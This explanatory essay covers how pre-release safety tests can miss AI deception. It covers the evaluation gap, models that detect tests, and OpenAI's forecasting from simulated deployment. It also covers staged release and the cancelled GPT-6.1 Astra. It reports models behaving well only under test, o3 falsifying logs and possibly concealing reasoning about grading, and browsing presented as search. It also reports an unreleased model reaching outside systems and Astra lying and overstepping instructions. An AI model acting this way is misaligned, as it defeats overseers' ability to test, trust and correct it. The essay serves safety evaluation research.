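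The system may only appear to behave well. Karnofsky compares this to Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while winning the Tour de France seven times. Investigators later found that he had been doping throughout. If developers change a model's training and then observe less deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or honest only where it would otherwise be caught. Karnofsky notes that the last outcome could still be useful if developers audited real use often enough.

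Karnofsky's next reason is that a system that behaves well while people can correct it or switch it off might not do so when they no longer can. King Lear judged his daughters by what they told him while he still ruled, and they treated him differently once he had given up the throne. Karnofsky compares the problem with Volkswagen's engines, which the company programmed to turn on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and working out how the software operated. Neither method is easy to use on AI, because people shouldn't give a system a real chance to take control just to see what it does, and they can't read a neural network the way an engineer reads engine software.

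The other two reasons concern systems that did not exist when he wrote. Researchers in 2022 had few models capable of deceiving their supervisors, so they were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. And if AI systems far surpass people, methods that worked on weaker systems may fail without anyone noticing.

The comparison with mice is now the most dated. Karnofsky expected that problem to be temporary, and by 2026 laboratories were measuring deception in their own models. The argument about power is still as hard to test as it was, and it depends on abilities that Bengio and colleagues judged current systems to lack in February 2026, though they saw improvement in relevant areas such as working without supervision.

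### The evaluation gap

Test results can mislead even when a system isn't deceiving anyone. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They trace this gap to three limits of current testing.

One problem with testing before release is poor construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it is meant to measure. Dangerous abilities are also harder to test, because a thorough test might require the model to carry out part of the dangerous activity.

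Tests also miss much of what happens between a model and its users. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. These failures were unintended, and the benchmarks didn't include the kinds of conversations in which they occurred.

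Testers cannot list every way a general-purpose system might fail, because they cannot list all its uses. A safeguard that works for the requests they thought of may not work when a user words the same request differently.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. The effect on a test score is easy to write down. Let a be a model's failure rate on cases it treats as tests and b its failure rate on cases it treats as real. Let t be the share of test cases that it treats as tests, and u the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Then

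rate in the test = t·a + (1 − t)·b

rate in use = u·a + (1 − u)·b

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by (t − u)·(b − a).

If the model recognises every test, t is 1 and the test measures only a. Running more tests of the same kind then narrows the margin of error around a but gives no information about b. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it takes a case to be a test (a = b). It also disappears if the model labels test cases and real cases as tests equally often (t = u), even if it still recognises some of the tests.

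Models have been good at recognising tests for some time. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes researchers who found that leading models "far outperform random chance" at identifying what a test measures, though they were not yet better than people. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, traces how this developed in the company's o3 model. In tests of whether o3 would behave badly, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during training meant to improve its abilities, which included no tests of that kind. Earlier work had shown that these thoughts affected how often the model misbehaved.

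Models rarely reason about grading or oversight in real use. The researchers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it does.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. In several of OpenAI's tests, o3 kept misbehaving at a high rate while it reasoned more and more about oversight. The difference b − a can therefore be negative, and a model may behave better with real users than a bad result in an artificial test suggests.

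The ambiguity that Karnofsky described appears in one of these tests, which checks whether a model will falsify a log. Late in the ability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9 percent. In the released version, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or not to put its reasoning about grading or oversight into words, and that they are still working on a way to tell which.

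### Tests built from real user traffic

Developers can bring t close to u by taking their test cases from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of this kind, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this and with identifying information removed.
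2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed automatic grader, and treat the result as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It labelled almost 100 percent of traditional tests, such as SWE-bench, as tests. Suppose a model never fails when it treats a case as a test and fails once in 1,000 uses otherwise. Its failure rate would be 0.0946 percent in real use and 0.0949 percent in the simulated conversations. In a traditional test, the rate would be close to zero, however many cases the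 test included.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure is 10. The simulation and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts both gave forecasts in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

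Over all 20 kinds, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because little changed. The worst forecast was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from imperfect imitation of the model's software tools. Changes in what users wrote mattered less, and with perfect imitation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that distribution shift between one version of a chatbot and the next causes fairly small errors, but that may not hold for a new kind of product that people use differently.

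Tools are hardest to simulate for agents, which may use them hundreds of times in one job. Letting an untested agent repeat old jobs with real tools could also be dangerous. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools when it tested GPT-5.5 on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When that model had enough information about the original sessions, a program could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones little better than chance.

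The method can't replace searches for rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a fault at that rate would still occur 500 times a day in a system handling 100 million messages daily. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Ordinary traffic also contains few of the situations that matter most to people concerned with safety. A reader of the LessWrong post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether the conversations that models still take for tests are largely the same ones that matter for safety. If they are, an average of 5 percent offers little reassurance, because t and u could be equal over all conversations but differ greatly in the dangerous ones. Past conversations also cannot show what a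 model would do with powers that no earlier model had.

Outsiders don't have access to a company's user traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, try a public collection of conversations instead. According to OpenAI, forecasts from 100,000 public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from its own recent data. A government could learn something from such a test without the company's help, but it would still need the company to provide the real rates to check the forecasts.

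The comparison after release may be the most useful part of the method. The Alignment Forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A benchmark score can't turn out to be wrong in this sense, because it doesn't predict anything in particular. The researchers found the 21-fold error because they had predicted a specific number.

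### Releasing in stages

The boundary between testing and use is blurry in practice, although the discussion above treats release as a single moment that separates them. Developers normally change a model's parameters during training and hold them constant afterwards, keep the model away from real systems until it is finished, and expect mistakes to do little harm before release and much more after it. Each of these has exceptions. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that KataGo's developers kept training it while people were using it. Ngo agreed that there is no sharp line, but he still thought people underrate the distinction.

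If there is no sharp line between testing and deployment, a developer can release a model gradually and learn at each step. Software companies already offer new versions to a few users before everyone else, as Karnofsky notes, and A/B tests work on the same principle. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses and its developer first gives it 1 percent of 100 million daily uses. About ten failures will occur on the first day, instead of the 1,000 expected with a full release. If monitoring catches each failure with probability d = 0.2, the developer has an 86 percent chance of noticing at least one that day.

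If failures are independent, the average number that occur up to and including the first one noticed is

1/d,

or five in this example. This number doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. When each failure costs an amount c, the expected damage before the developer can respond is about c/d. For a wrong answer or a badly formatted file, c/d is trivial, and releasing in stages will teach the developer more than any test could. For a leaked medical record it may be serious but bearable. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, dividing by d makes no practical difference, since the first one is already too many.

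Better monitoring raises d. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only in real use, and describes how a reasoning model can find them from users' responses. This works best when users can tell that something went wrong, because a user who never learns that an agent lied to them gives no sign of it.

Developers usually deploy a model inside their own company first. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole job instead of single steps. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use, which is evidence that tests built from real failures can help predict real behaviour.

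However, a system can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. The company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run. The lack of a sharp line between testing and release lets developers learn from realistic use before a full release, but it also creates this risk.

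Releasing in stages also relies on the later stages resembling the earlier ones. A small group of volunteers may not include the people who will misuse a model, and a model that handles 1 percent of a company's work has less access than it will when it handles all of it. Bengio and colleagues add that repairing a model after release disrupts the businesses that depend on it, and that current post-release measures have limited effect.

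### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release can lead a company to withhold a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. Overstepping instructions matters most in such tasks because nobody is watching each step.

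Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

A failed safety test is usually more informative than a passed one. A few clear cases of deception prove that a model can deceive, even if the test exaggerates how often it would do so. But ten thousand clean results don't rule out 30,000 failures a day once the model is in wide use. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that tests can catch a fault common enough to appear in them, and that a company will sometimes act on the result, but not how many faults such tests miss.

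How reliable a pass is also depends on what share of the models tested are unsafe. Suppose a test passes every safe model and one in ten unsafe ones. If half of the models tested are unsafe, 9 percent of those that pass are unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, the figure rises to 47 percent. It may be higher still if a developer keeps adjusting a rejected model until it passes, because changes aimed at the test can raise the pass rate of unsafe models above one in ten. Years of reusing the ImageNet test did little harm, but its users were not retraining their models on the specific test pictures the models got wrong. Developers who build tests from incidents and then train against those incidents are doing something close to that, so they need other tests that they keep out of development until the release decision.
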